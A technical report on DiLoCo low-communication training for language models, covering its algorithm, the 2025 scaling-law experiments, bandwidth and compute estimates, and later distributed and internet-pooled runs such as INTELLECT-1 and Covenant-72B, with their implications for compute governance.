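# DiLoCo scaling laws and what they mean for compute governance

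## How DiLoCo trains one model at several sites

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) trains one language model on several separate groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that most mechanisms for monitoring AI development through its hardware are based on the assumption that frontier training takes place on large clusters in identifiable data centres. DiLoCo reduces the technical need for a single cluster, which raises the questions of how well it works at scale and how much of this monitoring depends on training happening in one place.

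### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text, and compute a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error rises or falls as that weight increases. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 of these steps.

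A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers split the work across many chips. In data-parallel training, copies of the model process different shares of each batch. At the end of each step, they combine their gradients and every copy makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. This requires them to exchange roughly as much data as the model itself contains at every step. If one group of chips is slow, all the others wait.

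The time for such an exchange is about twice the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online engineering guide How To Scale Your Model. The chips can send the gradients for one layer of the model while they compute those for another, so the exchange delays training only when it takes longer than the computation. Such delays are fairly easy to avoid inside a cluster of Google's TPU v5p chips, whose links carry about 180 gigabytes a second along one axis of the network, but they are unavoidable over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates, as an extreme case, that at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one update of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

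### The algorithm

DiLoCo lets the copies drift apart for a while and then pulls them back together. It has two main settings: M, the number of replicas (separately training copies of the model), and H, the synchronisation interval (the number of steps each replica takes before the replicas are combined). One round goes like this:

1. All M replicas start from the same shared weights. Each has its own portion of the training text.
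2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's change using running averages of its recent gradients. Nothing passes between replicas during this time.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with, and sends the difference.
4. The system averages these differences across the replicas.
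5. An outer step applies the average to the shared weights, with momentum, and every replica continues from the result.

In the notation of Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, the paper that set out the scaling laws, θ stands for the weights and t for the step number. The averaged change is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}\right)$$

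The subtraction runs from old weights to new so that the result can stand in for a gradient, which an optimiser subtracts. The outer step feeds it to an optimiser called Nesterov momentum. Written out in full, as Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) do in *SNOO*, the update is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-H)} - \eta\left(\mu\, b^{(t)} + \Delta^{(t)}\right), \qquad b^{(t)} = \mu\, b^{(t-H)} + \Delta^{(t)}$$

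Here η is the outer learning rate, b is a fading sum of earlier averaged changes that starts at zero, and μ sets how much of that sum carries over each round. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the formula reduces to a plain average of the replicas' weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), who introduced DiLoCo, settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With those values, the first outer step moves the shared model 1.33 times as far as the replicas moved on average. If the replicas made the same average change every round, the factor would climb towards 7. Real changes partly cancel, so the actual factor is smaller, but the outer step still does more than average the replicas' weights.

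It is less clear why this works so well. The averaged change accumulates over many training steps, and Charles and colleagues point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the theory behind ordinary optimisers does not fully apply. The support for the method is mostly experimental. In the 2023 tests, Nesterov momentum did better than both plain averaging and an Adam-type outer optimiser.

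M depends largely on how many sites there are, and H on how slow the links between them are. A larger H reduces traffic but gives the replicas more time to diverge. On a model of 150 million parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. They used H = 500 for their main results, while the 2025 scaling-law experiments mostly used H = 30.

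With M = 1 there is nothing to average, but DiLoCo still differs from data-parallel training because it adds an outer update. After the single replica takes H ordinary steps, the outer step moves its weights again, using momentum from earlier rounds. The most similar method is Lookahead, a 2019 optimiser that keeps a fast and a slow set of weights and periodically moves the slow set towards the fast one. Kallusky and colleagues show that DiLoCo with one replica and μ = 0 is exactly Lookahead.

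Running M = 1 saves no communication, since chips within the replica still exchange gradients at every step, but it is a valuable control. Comparing it with data-parallel training isolates the effect of the outer step, and comparing it with M = 2 shows how much splitting training across replicas hurts performance. Without this control, it would be easy to attribute gains from the extra momentum to the splitting.

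Few of DiLoCo's ingredients were new in 2023. In local SGD, machines take several plain gradient steps before averaging their weights, and Charles and colleagues trace versions of the idea back to 1993. Brendan McMahan and colleagues developed federated averaging in 2017 to train models across mobile devices without collecting the users' data. Later researchers replaced the plain average with an outer optimiser. One group had already tried Nesterov momentum as the outer optimiser, but only on a one-layer network with two replicas that synchronised every 20 steps. A 2021 study of image classifiers had also concluded that local SGD has problems at scale.

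Douillard and colleagues used AdamW to train each replica, Nesterov momentum to apply the replicas' combined updates, and a much longer interval between exchanges. They tested this method on transformers of 60 to 400 million parameters. In their main test, eight replicas exchanged updates 500 times less often than in data-parallel training and reached a slightly lower perplexity, 15.02 against 15.30. That run started from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps, but starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

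### A worked bandwidth example

A model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it one way between two sites over a link of 10 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) takes 16 seconds. Charles and colleagues estimate that each step takes 0.8 seconds of computation for a model of this size.

If the sites synchronize after every step (H = 1) and the chips wait for each transfer, the chips compute for 0.8 seconds and then sit idle for 16, so they are busy about 5% of the time. At H = 30, they compute for 24 seconds between transfers and are busy 60% of the time. At H = 300, they compute for four minutes and are busy 94% of the time.

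Each transfer is as large as before but happens less often, so DiLoCo divides total traffic by H without reducing peak bandwidth (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Later streaming versions also lower the peak by sending the weights in pieces. In the idealised timing model of Charles and colleagues, traffic between sites takes up at most half of all communication time once H reaches the ratio of internal to external bandwidth. With 400 Gbit/s inside each site and 10 Gbit/s between them, this threshold is H = 40.

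The example understates the data transferred, because a full averaging exchange among many nodes moves nearly twice the model's size through each of them. It also leaves out overlapping the transfer with computation, which reduces the time chips spend waiting. Charles and colleagues used a simulator that includes such overlap to estimate the bandwidth different models would need. The table gives their figures for 50% compute utilisation, meaning that the chips spend half the total time computing.

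| Gbit/s needed for 50% utilisation | 10B (Chinchilla-style) | 405B (Llama 3) | 671B (DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 104.8 | 126.5 | 323.8 |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 49.4 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

For Llama 3, the 405-billion-parameter model, the requirement falls from 126.5 Gbit/s with data-parallel training to 2.0 Gbit/s at H = 100, a factor of about 63. A hand calculation roughly agrees. At 2 bytes per parameter, one transfer at 2.0 Gbit/s takes 54 minutes, and 100 steps at the estimated 26 seconds each take 43 minutes. In the table, the requirement grows much more slowly than model size. Llama 3 is 40 times the size of the smallest model but needs only slightly more bandwidth, because each of its steps takes far longer to compute. DeepSeek-V3 needs more because it uses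 only some of its weights for each piece of text, so it has more weights to send per second of computing.

Half utilisation is a low target, though, because a developer running at that level pays for twice the chip time it uses. At the highest utilisation in the simulations, the 405-billion-parameter model needs 126.5 Gbit/s with DiLoCo at H = 100 and 323.8 Gbit/s with data-parallel training, so the saving shrinks from a factor of 63 at half utilisation to about 2.6. Plain DiLoCo sends everything at once while the replicas wait, and near full utilisation there is almost no time for waiting.

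All of these figures are simulated. Charles and colleagues estimated the step times for a 405-billion-parameter model from a formula, rather than training one with DiLoCo, and assumed that the chips reach 60% of their peak speed. The simulator comes from Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), who caution in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that it models only the bandwidth between data centres and ignores the links inside them. It also doesn't estimate the quality of the resulting model. A long interval that looks efficient in the table could still raise evaluation loss, the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on, and only real training runs can show whether it does.

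### What DiLoCo leaves unchanged

Each replica still has to hold and train the whole model. Storing 405 billion parameters and their AdamW optimizer state takes roughly 10 bytes per parameter under the assumptions in How To Scale Your Model, or about 4 terabytes. That would fill more than 40 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each before any text went through the model, and finishing in a reasonable time takes far more chips. The chips within a replica exchange data constantly, so they still need the same fast links. DiLoCo also needs more memory than data-parallel training, because each replica stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66%, although much of it can sit in cheaper memory.

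DiLoCo reduces the number of chips that have to be in one place. With eight equal replicas, a run on 80,000 chips could be split across eight sites of 10,000 chips each. Each site would still be a large facility that uses a lot of power.

Total compute does not fall either. By the standard estimate, training takes six FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP with either method. In the timing model of Charles and colleagues, the number of chips depends on the size of the model and the batch, not on the method or M. DiLoCo can even waste some compute. In the 2023 experiments, it reached a perplexity of 15.02 with eight replicas. Ordinary training used the same compute to take eight times as many steps in sequence, and reached a better perplexity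 of 14.72 but took eight times as long. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) conclude in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute, without implying that developers need less of it.

### Distributed and decentralised training

The same algorithm serves two different kinds of project, which are often conflated in policy discussions. Kryś and colleagues propose calling them distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites. Their examples are GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, which OpenAI and Google trained across several data centres. In decentralised training, many parties pool their compute over the internet and nobody owns all of the hardware. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on contributed machines on several continents.

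Not all sources use these terms the same way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, which counts as distributed training in this report.

Large companies and volunteers train across sites for different reasons and over different links. A large company does it mainly because it is hard to secure enough electricity in one location. It can also rent or lay fibre, and Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that unused cable across the United States could carry enough traffic to keep distant sites synchronised. For such a company, DiLoCo is a convenience that makes cheaper links or longer distances practical. Volunteers on home connections need DiLoCo or something like it. At 60 megabits a second, the 160 gigabits in the example above take about 44 minutes to upload, against four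 minutes of computing at H = 300. Decentralised projects therefore need longer intervals between synchronisations, slower steps or heavy compression on top of the basic method.

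## What the 2025 scaling-law experiments found

The bandwidth savings matter only if the model is about as good as one trained in a single cluster. Charles and colleagues tested this by training models of nine sizes with both methods. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss or best settings of larger runs from smaller ones. Developers rely on such formulas because a frontier run costs too much to repeat with different settings.

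### How the experiments worked

The team searched for the best settings at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. At each size they used data-parallel training and DiLoCo with M = 1, 2, 4 and 8. They tried learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) spaced by a factor of about 1.4, and batch sizes spaced by a factor of two. For DiLoCo they also tried five outer learning rates between 0.2 and 1.0. They widened the search whenever the best result lay at the edge of the range, and kept the lowest loss for each combination of size and method.

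The replicas synchronised every 30 steps. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. (The paper lists only 70 million tokens for the smallest model, or two per parameter, which is probably a misprint.) The text came from C4, a public collection of web pages, and the team measured loss on a part of C4 held out from training.

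Replicas split each batch equally, so with eight replicas, each processed an eighth of it. Adding replicas therefore did not add compute or data, and all methods at a given model size used the same number of tokens.

A full search over settings at 4 and 10 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the team used settings predicted by their scaling laws. They trained only data-parallel models and DiLoCo with one, two and four replicas. These runs were the main test of the laws. Even the largest used thousands of times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for the biggest models of 2025. All of the models were dense, meaning that, unlike DeepSeek-V3, they use every weight for every token.

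Charles and colleagues later presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same title and the same claims in the abstract.

### Loss at each model size

The table gives the evaluation loss of data-parallel training at six of the nine sizes, and how far DiLoCo's loss was above (+) or below (−) it, calculated from the losses in the paper.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
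|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | −0.09% | +0.66% | +1.98% | +3.90% |
| 335M | 2.784 | −0.25% | +0.14% | +0.86% | +2.05% |
| 1.3B | 2.460 | −0.37% | +0.16% | +0.49% | +1.34% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.39% | −0.13% | +0.26% | +1.07% |
| 4B | 2.224 | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.27% | not tested |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

DiLoCo does better relative to data-parallel training as models grow. With eight replicas, its loss is 3.9% higher than data-parallel training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, its loss goes from 0.7% higher to slightly lower over the same range. At 10 billion parameters, the loss is 2.086 with one or two replicas and 2.096 with four, compared with 2.090 for data-parallel training.

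Charles and colleagues describe this improvement as monotonic, but it mostly stops above 2.4 billion parameters. The gap for four replicas is 0.26% at 2.4 billion, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4 billion figure, but the losses listed beside it work out to 0.27%.) The lead for one replica (M = 1) halves, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The trend may have flattened, or the predicted settings for the two largest sizes may have been slightly off.

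Settings matter at this level of precision. The team predicted them in two ways, with a separate formula for each M and with one joint formula for all values of M. For the 10-billion-parameter model with one replica, the joint formula's settings gave a loss of 2.086 and the separate formula's gave 2.103, a difference four times the gap between data-parallel training and the best DiLoCo results in the table. Data-parallel training had only one set of predicted settings, so a second set might have improved its loss too. The paper also gives a single loss for each setting, without error bars. However, two replicas beat data-parallel training at 4 and 10 billion parameters under both sets of predictions, so that result is more reliable than the others.

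### Batch size, outer learning rate and longer runs

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data-parallel training does. As the batch size doubled or quadrupled, the loss of data-parallel training rose quickly, while that of DiLoCo with one replica hardly changed. With large enough batches, even DiLoCo with eight replicas did better than data-parallel training. At 2.4 billion parameters, the best batch size under the fitted laws was about 2.5 times the data-parallel one for two replicas and about 3.5 times for eight.

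Larger batches are useful because the number of tokens is fixed. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner. Fewer steps also mean fewer synchronisations, which helps explain how Charles and colleagues cut total communication more than 100-fold in the largest runs while synchronising every 30 steps.

The best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas (M) and the number of training steps between synchronizations (H), but hardly at all on model size once models reached 335 million parameters. A developer can therefore tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The best rate rose with both M and H. The increase with H surprised the team, because replicas diverge more when H is larger, which would seem to call for smaller outer steps.

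The team varied the synchronisation interval, H, from 1 to 300 and re-tuned only the outer learning rate. H = 1 gave the worst loss, even though the replicas exchange data most often at that setting. Above H = 1, loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly for larger models, so the team concluded that large models can synchronise quite infrequently. They show these results only as curves. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising H from 30 to 240 increased loss by 2.0% for a model of 178 million parameters with eight replicas.

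*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite effect of model size. Raising H to 1,000 steps made little difference at 160 million parameters but gave noticeably worse results at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model trained on a different dataset from the 600-million-parameter one, so size may not fully explain the difference. H = 1,000 is also well beyond the range that Charles and colleagues tried. Still, assuming that very long intervals become safer as models grow would be risky.

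The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also lower than many developers use, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Charles and colleagues therefore trained some models on 4 and 16 times as many tokens, using one, two and four replicas and a larger text collection, Dolma. They kept the earlier settings. The curves for all methods stayed nearly parallel, and DiLoCo with one replica remained slightly ahead. So DiLoCo's results hold for longer training, at least for up to four replicas and 2.4 billion parameters.

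### The fitted laws and where they cross

For each method, the team fitted a power law to the best losses at the seven smaller sizes. With N for the number of parameters and L for loss, the laws for data-parallel training and two replicas are

$$L_{\text{DP}} = 18.129\,N^{-0.0953}, \qquad L_{M=2} = 18.768\,N^{-0.0969}$$

The first number sets the overall height of each curve and the exponent sets how fast loss falls with size. DiLoCo starts higher and falls slightly faster, so the curves must cross somewhere. Setting them equal gives

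$$N^{0.0969-0.0953} = \frac{18.768}{18.129} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 1.0352^{\,1/0.0016} \approx 2.5 \text{ billion}$$

The point where the curves cross depends on a difference of 0.0016 between two exponents that the paper rounds to four decimal places. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0017. The curves cross at 11 billion parameters if it is 0.0015 and at 0.7 billion if it is 0.0017.

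| Replicas | Predicted crossing | Range from rounding alone | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5B | 0.7B to 11B | Ahead at 2.4B, 4B and 10B |
| 4 | 4.0B | 2.3B to 7.2B | 0.29% behind at 10B |
| 8 | 9.6B | 6.8B to 14B | 1.1% behind at 2.4B, untested above |

The team has the unrounded exponents, so rounding is a problem only for readers of the paper, but it shows how sensitive the crossing is to small changes in the exponents. Each exponent comes from just seven model sizes, and the statistical uncertainty is probably larger than the rounding error.

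At 10 billion parameters, the scaling laws predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would be 0.22% ahead of data-parallel training, and it was 0.19% ahead. With four replicas, the law (19.762·N^−0.0992 for M = 4) predicted a lead of about 0.4%, but DiLoCo was 0.29% behind. The predicted model size at which DiLoCo with eight replicas overtakes data-parallel training is therefore a weak basis for planning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* later compared eight replicas with data-parallel training at up to 9 billion parameters, but used a modified algorithm.

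The laws also predict loss less accurately than they predict small differences between methods. For data-parallel training at 10 billion parameters, they predict a loss of 2.02, and the actual loss was 2.09. This 3.5% error is reasonable for a forecast at four times the largest fitted size, and Charles and colleagues count it as a success, but it is more than ten times DiLoCo's lead or deficit at that size. Much of the error probably affects all methods equally and cancels out when they are compared, but the M = 4 result suggests that some of it does not.

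Part of the problem is that the formula is a simple power law, in which loss falls towards zero as models grow, but no model can remove all the unpredictability in real text. The actual data-parallel losses were 0.5% above the fitted curve at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.9% at 4 billion and 3.5% at 10 billion, as expected if loss is levelling off.

### What more replicas cost

The joint law puts model size and the number of replicas in one formula:

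$$L = 19.226\,N^{-0.0985}\,M^{0.0116}$$

Doubling M multiplies loss by 2^0.0116, or about 1.008, so each doubling adds about 0.8% to loss, whatever the model's size. Because loss falls so slowly with scale, even small differences take substantial extra compute to make up.

To convert the penalty into compute, suppose a developer makes up for it by training a larger model on proportionally more text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, compute comes to 120N². Loss therefore falls with compute to the power of 0.0985/2, or about 0.049, and lowering it by 1% takes roughly 22% more compute. Cancelling the factor M^0.0116 requires multiplying compute by

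$$M^{\,2 \times 0.0116/0.0985} = M^{0.236}$$

This comes to 1.63 for 8 replicas and about 9 for 10,000. Epoch AI, drawing on the same paper, estimated that going from one replica to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute, and that 10,000 replicas would "naively" need six times as much. The two estimates use essentially the same reasoning. Extending a factor of 1.5 from 8 replicas to 10,000 at a constant rate per doubling gives 6, while extending 1.63 gives about 9, so a difference of less than 10% at 8 replicas grows to almost 50% at 10,000.

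Both figures are extrapolations, since the data stop at eight replicas. The data also suggest that the joint law is too simple. It applies the same percentage penalty at every model size, but the main finding of the experiments was that the penalty shrinks as models grow. By the same conversion, eight replicas need about 2.2 times the compute of one replica at 35 million parameters, but only about 1.3 times at 2.4 billion. The joint law therefore probably overstates the penalty for using a few replicas to train large models.

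For many replicas, however, the joint law probably underestimates loss, because it assumes that each doubling adds a constant 0.8%, while the measured increase grows with each doubling. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to two raised loss by 0.26%, from two to four by 0.39%, and from four to eight by 0.81%. When Horoi and colleagues trained their 178-million-parameter model with 128 replicas, loss was 17% higher than with one replica, whereas the joint law predicts a 6% increase. They kept the total batch fixed, which left each replica only about 4,000 tokens per step, and a larger batch might have reduced the increase.

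Charles and colleagues also tried three other formulas, fitting each to the smaller models and checking it against the four DiLoCo losses at 2.4 billion parameters. The joint power law missed by 0.44% on average. The best alternative missed by 0.25%:

$$L = A\,N^{\alpha+\beta M} + C$$

C is a floor below which loss cannot fall, and M changes how quickly loss approaches it. This formula fits well within the tested range, but it cannot hold for thousands of replicas. If more replicas raise loss, β must be positive, so with enough replicas the whole exponent becomes positive and the formula predicts that larger models do worse than smaller ones. A third formula adds a separate term for replicas, so that they raise loss by the same amount at every model size. The team used the 2.4-billion-parameter results both to choose among fits and to score them, so the errors look somewhat smaller than they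 would on fresh data. They leave the right formula as an open problem. Until someone settles it, an estimate for 10,000 replicas depends as much on the choice of formula as on the experiments.

### How close the match with data-parallel training is

"Matches data-parallel training" is a fair description of DiLoCo with two replicas at 10 billion parameters. The 0.19% lead is equivalent to about 4% of the training compute, and the 0.29% deficit with four replicas is equivalent to about 6%. Either difference would matter little to a developer who could not assemble enough chips in one place.

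The data-parallel baseline lacks DiLoCo's outer step. DiLoCo with a single replica, which has that step but doesn't split training, beat the baseline at every model size, and a company with one large cluster could get the same benefit by adding the step. Comparing several replicas with one is therefore a fairer test of splitting.

On that comparison, two replicas do 0.26% worse than one at 2.4 billion parameters and no measurably worse at 10 billion. Four replicas do about 0.5% worse at 10 billion, equivalent to losing about 10% of the compute. Two replicas beat one at 4 and 10 billion parameters with the settings from the separate formulas, but mainly because those settings suited the single replica badly, so splitting does not clearly improve the model. When there are few replicas, DiLoCo keeps the harm from splitting small enough for the outer momentum to offset.

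Other teams have found the same pattern. In *MuLoCo* (2025), Thérien, Huang and colleagues carefully tuned both DiLoCo and data-parallel training on a model of 416 million parameters. DiLoCo did better with one and two replicas, but its results got steadily worse as the number of replicas rose to 16. Kallusky and colleagues also got their best results with a single replica, and they attribute DiLoCo's strength mainly to the Nesterov momentum in the outer step. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation for how several replicas can keep up with data-parallel training.

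Researchers agree less about how much the outer step helps. In the Charles experiments at 2.4 billion parameters, the advantage of the single-replica version (M = 1) was equivalent to about 8% of the compute. Kallusky and colleagues report that ordinary training would need 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute to match their single-replica version, in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. Some of the difference may come from batch size. Kallusky and colleagues used the same batch of about 500,000 tokens for every model in their smaller public tests, and Charles and colleagues found that the advantage of M = 1 grows with the batch. If the larger estimate is right, a baseline without the outer step is a poor measure of what a single cluster can achieve.

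The claims about speed need more caution than those about loss. Charles and colleagues found DiLoCo faster in almost every setting, even with fast links between sites, but they calculated the training times from a formula. The formula assumes chips that sustain 300 trillion operations a second and networks of 10, 100 or 400 Gbit/s, which the team says do not represent any actual system. It also assumes that a developer can use twice as many chips whenever the batch doubles. With fast links, most of DiLoCo's advantage depends on that assumption, because the time saved comes from taking fewer, larger steps. The formula also adds communication time to computing time in full, although real systems overlap the two. This inflates the estimated time most for data-parallel training, which communicates at every step.

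## What larger and more scattered training runs have shown since

The 2025 experiments stopped at 10 billion parameters and eight replicas, and Charles and colleagues calculated training times instead of measuring them between distant sites. Later work has tested larger models, more replicas and real long-distance links, though rarely all three in the same run.

### Replicas that do not wait for one another

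In plain DiLoCo, all replicas stop training while they exchange the whole model, and they must wait for the slowest one. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes most of the delay caused by the exchange. It divides the weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different step. The replicas keep training while they exchange a fragment, and merge the result a few steps later.

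Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from April 2026, also stops the replicas from waiting for one another. Its experiments used 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so each replica sent one fragment per step and allowed two steps for it to come back. In the earlier 10-billion-parameter example, a fragment would be about 6.7 gigabits. With steps of 0.8 seconds, a connection carrying a steady 8.3 Gbit/s in each direction would keep up without a pause, whereas data-parallel training would need to move all 160 gigabits in 0.8 seconds.

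The replicas send their fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser needs it from only a minimum number of replicas, which Google usually set to one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It then averages what has arrived, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens, and applies the outer step. A replica that breaks down drops out of the average and can later rejoin by copying the current state from another replica.

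The brief wait made a large difference when Google tested it with eight replicas on two types of chip. The slowest replica was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added some artificial variation in speed. When the system waited for all eight to report, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Proceeding as soon as one had reported raised this to 100% but lowered the average score on image benchmarks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief wait kept useful work at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

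With eight replicas, the method matched the benchmark scores of data-parallel training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. It also matched them for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. But benchmark scores are less sensitive than loss. One of the mixture-of-experts models averaged 67.9 on text benchmarks when trained without hardware failures and 68.4 when trained with them. Failures should not improve a model, so differences of half a point are probably noise. That much noise could easily hide a loss gap of around 1%, like the one Charles and colleagues found with eight replicas.

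The clearest gain is in reliability. Google simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip fails every 26 seconds. Each failure interrupts the whole run in data-parallel training, even in a version that can drop failed chips and continue. In a test that trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work with eight decoupled replicas, compared with 58% with data-parallel training. Average text scores were nearly equal, at 69.8 and 69.7 respectively. The test used only thousands of real chips, but the result still gives a company a reason to split training into replicas even if all its chips are on one campus.

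Decoupled replicas can also use spare chips that become available for part of a run. In one test, Google started with four replicas and increased to 16 for periods covering half of the total compute. Training took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra chips and a lowest possible figure of 50%.

### Training across real distances

Companies with good network links can train models across distant sites without DiLoCo. NVIDIA reports training the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 340B across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with about 1,500 GPUs in each. The run reached over 96% of the speed of a single site with 3,072 GPUs. NVIDIA overlapped the communication within and between sites, and does not mention DiLoCo in its account. This was a vendor's test of speed, but the model was 34 times the size of the largest in the DiLoCo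 scaling-law experiments.

In November 2026, the AI company Core Automation reported training a model of about 32 billion parameters across sites some 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to cover that distance. This delay is negligible for replicas that exchange updates every few minutes. Data-parallel training would face it at least once per step, which is tolerable when steps take many seconds but slows training significantly when they take less than one.

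The same reasoning supports much larger plans. Epoch AI concluded that its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run was technically feasible with data parallelism. The run would use spare capacity at 23 existing gas power plants, with new data centres nearby connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

### Pooling compute over the internet

Decentralised projects have far less bandwidth and can't control which participants stay. The 2024 INTELLECT-1 run was an early demonstration at a useful scale. It used DiLoCo to train a model on a trillion tokens, with at most 14 approved machines of eight H100 GPUs each. The replicas trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges (H = 100) and spent 8.3 minutes synchronising at the peak configuration, so they computed about 82% of the time.

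*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could take part, a requirement that rules out most hobbyists. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but never more than 20 in one round, and the average round had 16.9. Fewer people took part than the team had planned for, so it had to extend the training schedule to reach its token target.

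The method, SparseLoCo, is DiLoCo with very heavy compression. Each replica divides its weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each, rounded to 2 bits. It keeps what it did not send and adds it to a later round. If e is this leftover and Δ is the replica's latest change, the message sent and the new leftover are

$$\hat{\Delta} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e + \Delta)\big), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = \beta e + \Delta - \hat{\Delta}$$

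Top-k selects the largest values, Q rounds them, and β = 0.95 makes unsent leftovers fade slowly, so small but consistent changes build up until they are large enough to send. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction by a factor of about 146.

An open run also has to guard against participants who cheat to collect rewards, which the project paid through a blockchain. A validator tested a sample of the submitted changes by measuring how much each one reduced the model's loss, both on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. Participants who had copied someone else's work would tend to score badly, because their changes would help no more on their assigned data than on other data. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting changes at any time, and the validator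 accepted changes from about 17 of them.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the replicas were computing 94.5% of the time. They give the link limits as 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but these speeds are too slow for the reported times. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes, which would cut the computing share to about 60%. The figures roughly agree if the limits were really in megabytes a second, which would make them eight times higher. In that case, each participant had a download connection of around 4 gigabits a second, which is typical of a data centre rather than a home.

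The model's quality is easier to check because the team evaluated it alongside models trained on conventional clusters. The FLOP figures in the table are estimates (6 × parameters × tokens), and the last column is the average score on the paper's seven benchmarks.

| Model | Trained | Parameters, tokens | FLOP | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10B, 1T | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 57.7 |
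| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72B, 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | In a cluster | 65B, 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a cluster | 70B, 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, and a little worse than LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half that model's compute. Pooled training can therefore produce a competent model of this size, but it may still have been less efficient than training in one cluster. Better data could have hidden the difference, since LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and public training data has improved since. Covenant-72B also finished its training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, over a quarter of it instructions. A fair test would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, which no one has done at 72 billion parameters.

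A large pooled run can also produce a weak model. Psyche Consilience used approved participants and a different optimiser to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. The checkpoint from its first run scored 24.2 on MMLU, slightly below the 25 expected from random guessing.

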